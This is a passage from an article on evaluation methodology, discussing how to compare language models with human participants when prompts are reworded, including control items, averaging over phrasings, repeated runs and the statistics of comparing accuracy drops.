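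Dyrmishi and colleagues paid the participants they recruited online £3 each, an average of £9.89 an hour, and accepted only those who passed two attention checks. This probably improved the answers, but if researchers exclude careless people and keep all of a model's answers, they compare people at their best with the model's average performance. Reporting the human scores before and after the exclusions would show how much this matters.

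The time allowed should depend on the claim. If the claim is that anybody can see the answer at a glance, it is fair to give people a short deadline, but not to compare them with a model that does a long hidden calculation. If the claim is about what people can work out, a deadline adds an auxiliary demand.

#### Which people to recruit

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. That sample suits the claim that ordinary people find a change trivial. A researcher who claims that a new name would never confuse a schoolchild should test schoolchildren. The reworded exam question about Maslow needs students who know the theory, to check whether they would recognise it as a "ladder of necessities".

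Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team as human participants, and criticise published comparisons that omit basic facts about the people tested. One claim that a program classified images better than humans relied on a single person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how much time they had, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Studies of small prompt changes could easily report the same facts.

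### Control items for the other demands

Even under matched conditions, a wrong answer doesn't show which necessary skill was missing. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes a model of test-taking from educational research that captures this difficulty. In the model, a test-taker who has all the skills needed for a question answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks at least one of those skills answers correctly with probability g, by guessing or taking a shortcut.

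If s is 0.05 and g is 0.5, a test-taker who lacks one of the required skills is ten times as likely to answer wrongly as one who has them all. But in the story about the transparent bag, the missing skill could be reasoning about beliefs or simply knowing that people can see through clear plastic.

Ten control questions could separate these explanations. They might describe a person in front of a clear box and ask what the person can see, without asking about beliefs. A model that doesn't know people can see through clear plastic would get all ten right by guessing only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that does know. If a model passes these controls and still fails the story, missing knowledge about clear plastic probably isn't the reason. If it fails the controls, the story is a poor test of its theory of mind.

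The control questions should not supply the inference that the story is meant to test. The question "Can Sam see the popcorn?" may draw attention to the fact that the model ignored, so researchers should ask it in a separate conversation or about a different story.

The format of the answer may also need a control. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models. In one task, the models classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven models always made the same bet, including some that classified the strings accurately, which suggests they couldn't tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

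The researchers then repeated the task with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Of the 51 models in this test, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, regardless of how many sweets it stood for, so their constant bets mostly reflected a preference for a label.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether the differences from people remained among models that met a minimum standard on each task. This is a sensible control, but a low standard admits weak models. In a memory task, models only had to do better than chance. Of the 32 that did, 19 had a balanced accuracy below 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

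### Many phrasings and repeated runs

A single phrasing may happen to suit or confuse a particular model. Jo and Wilson express this by writing the score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's ability on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the phrasing xᵢ, and εᵢ is random variation between runs. (This s is unrelated to the chance of a slip.) A researcher who uses only one phrasing can't separate θᵢ from s(xᵢ). If the effects of natural phrasings average to zero, the average score over many phrasings approaches θᵢ.

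They measure how far the original phrasing departs from this average by the discrepancy

Dᵢ = (score on the original phrasing) − (average score over the other phrasings)

If a model solves a question on 90% of runs with the published wording but on 75% of runs across twenty other wordings, the difference, D, is 15 points, and the published wording made the model look better than it usually does. A negative D means it made the model look worse.

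Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with 20 phrasings and 20 runs. On some tasks, the average discrepancy was as large as 15 points, positive or negative. On a rhyming task, it was negative for one Llama model but positive for one Qwen model, so no single correction would work for every model. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, the discrepancies were mostly below 8 points when the models recommended films and somewhat larger on difficult science questions. These models are no longer new, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

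Researchers have to check every phrasing before they average the scores, because averaging doesn't repair faulty questions. One of the paper's sample questions asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The sample rewording offers "bear" or "wear", both of which rhyme with it. This may be only a misprint, but if it occurred in the test, a model could lose points for a correct answer. Researchers also have to choose phrasings that people would use, since twenty strange ones would only give a precise estimate of how the model handles strange wording.

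#### Why repeating one prompt isn't enough

Repeated runs reduce random variation, but they leave the effect of the phrasing untouched. With m phrasings and r runs of each, the variance of the average score on a question is

(variance between phrasings) / m + (variance between runs) / (m × r)

Suppose a model solves a question 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across phrasings. The variance between phrasings is then 0.01, and the variance between runs of the same phrasing is about 0.15. Running one phrasing 20 times gives a standard error of about 13 points, while running 20 phrasings once each gives about 9 points. A few runs of each phrasing are still useful because they show whether the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

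Running a prompt twenty times on one model is more like asking one person the same question twenty times than asking twenty people. Wu and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and found that a model's responses varied little, whereas people differ in knowledge, attention and how they read a question. Repeated runs can show how consistent that model is, but not how other models would answer.

People should see the same range of phrasings as the models. Each person needs to answer only one phrasing of a question, if the researchers assign the phrasings at random.

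### Comparing the two drops

The most relevant comparison is not whether the model's score fell, but whether it fell further than people's:

(model on originals − model on altered items) − (people on originals − people on altered items)

Suppose that a model's accuracy falls from 96% to 80% and people's falls from 92% to 90%, with 50 independent answers to each version from each. The model's drop of 16 points is statistically significant and the human drop of 2 points isn't. It is tempting to conclude that the change affects the model more than people. But the difference between the drops is 14 points, and its 95% interval is

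0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.0040 + 0.0033) ≈ −0.03 to 0.31

where the figures under the root are the variances of the two drops. The interval includes zero, so this study hasn't established that the drops differ. The human group contributes almost as much uncertainty as the model, and extra runs of the model can't remove it.

Because of the scale problem, the researchers should also either choose how to measure a drop before they see the results, or use items on which people and the model score about the same with the original prompts.

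Similar drops can still come from different mistakes. In a memory task used by Hou and colleagues, the test-taker sees a series of letters and has to say whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at a different distance. Both people and models wrongly accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters. But models also accepted 33% of those other letters, compared with 7% for people. Reporting only the extra errors on lures would have made people and models look more alike than they were.

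Hou and colleagues took their human scores from earlier experiments and did not test people on the text versions they gave the models. Their models could also look back at earlier letters. The differences in scores therefore reflect both the change of format and any difference between people and models, and a matched human control would separate the two.

### When reliability is the aim

How much a change to the prompt lowers people's accuracy may seem irrelevant to somebody who only wants a model that works. A hospital, for example, needs an accurate summary of a patient's notes whether or not a doctor would have misread the same wording.

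Golsefid's measure of failure compares each model only with itself, finding the lowest of five levels of perturbation at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the original problems. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks should mainly predict outcomes in actual use, such as failures and safety incidents. They accept that performance in use is the final test of success, but argue that scientific claims about ability need a clearer interpretation.

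The objection is right that human errors don't excuse an unreliable product, so a human control group isn't needed. People still need to check the items, however. If an altered note has two reasonable readings, a model that chooses one hasn't necessarily failed, though a good system might ask which was meant. Golsefid relied on language models to check that the perturbations preserved meaning, so some of the recorded failures may be due to faulty items.

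The intended use also affects which perturbations matter. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a fake news story has to deceive readers as well as get past a filter. If the changes that get it past the filter also make the story absurd, the mistake does little harm. In a system where no person reads the text, the same mistake could be serious.

A drop from a model's own baseline doesn't measure reliability either. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 98% to 77% and another's from 60% to 50%. By the 80% rule, only the first has collapsed, although it still makes fewer than half as many errors as the second. A buyer needs to know the model's error rate on the kind of text it will process.

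Human scores matter again when the model would replace people, but the buyer should compare error rates rather than drops in accuracy. If altering the notes lowers a model's accuracy from 99% to 95% and doctors' from 92% to 90%, the model loses twice as many points but still makes half as many mistakes on the altered notes.
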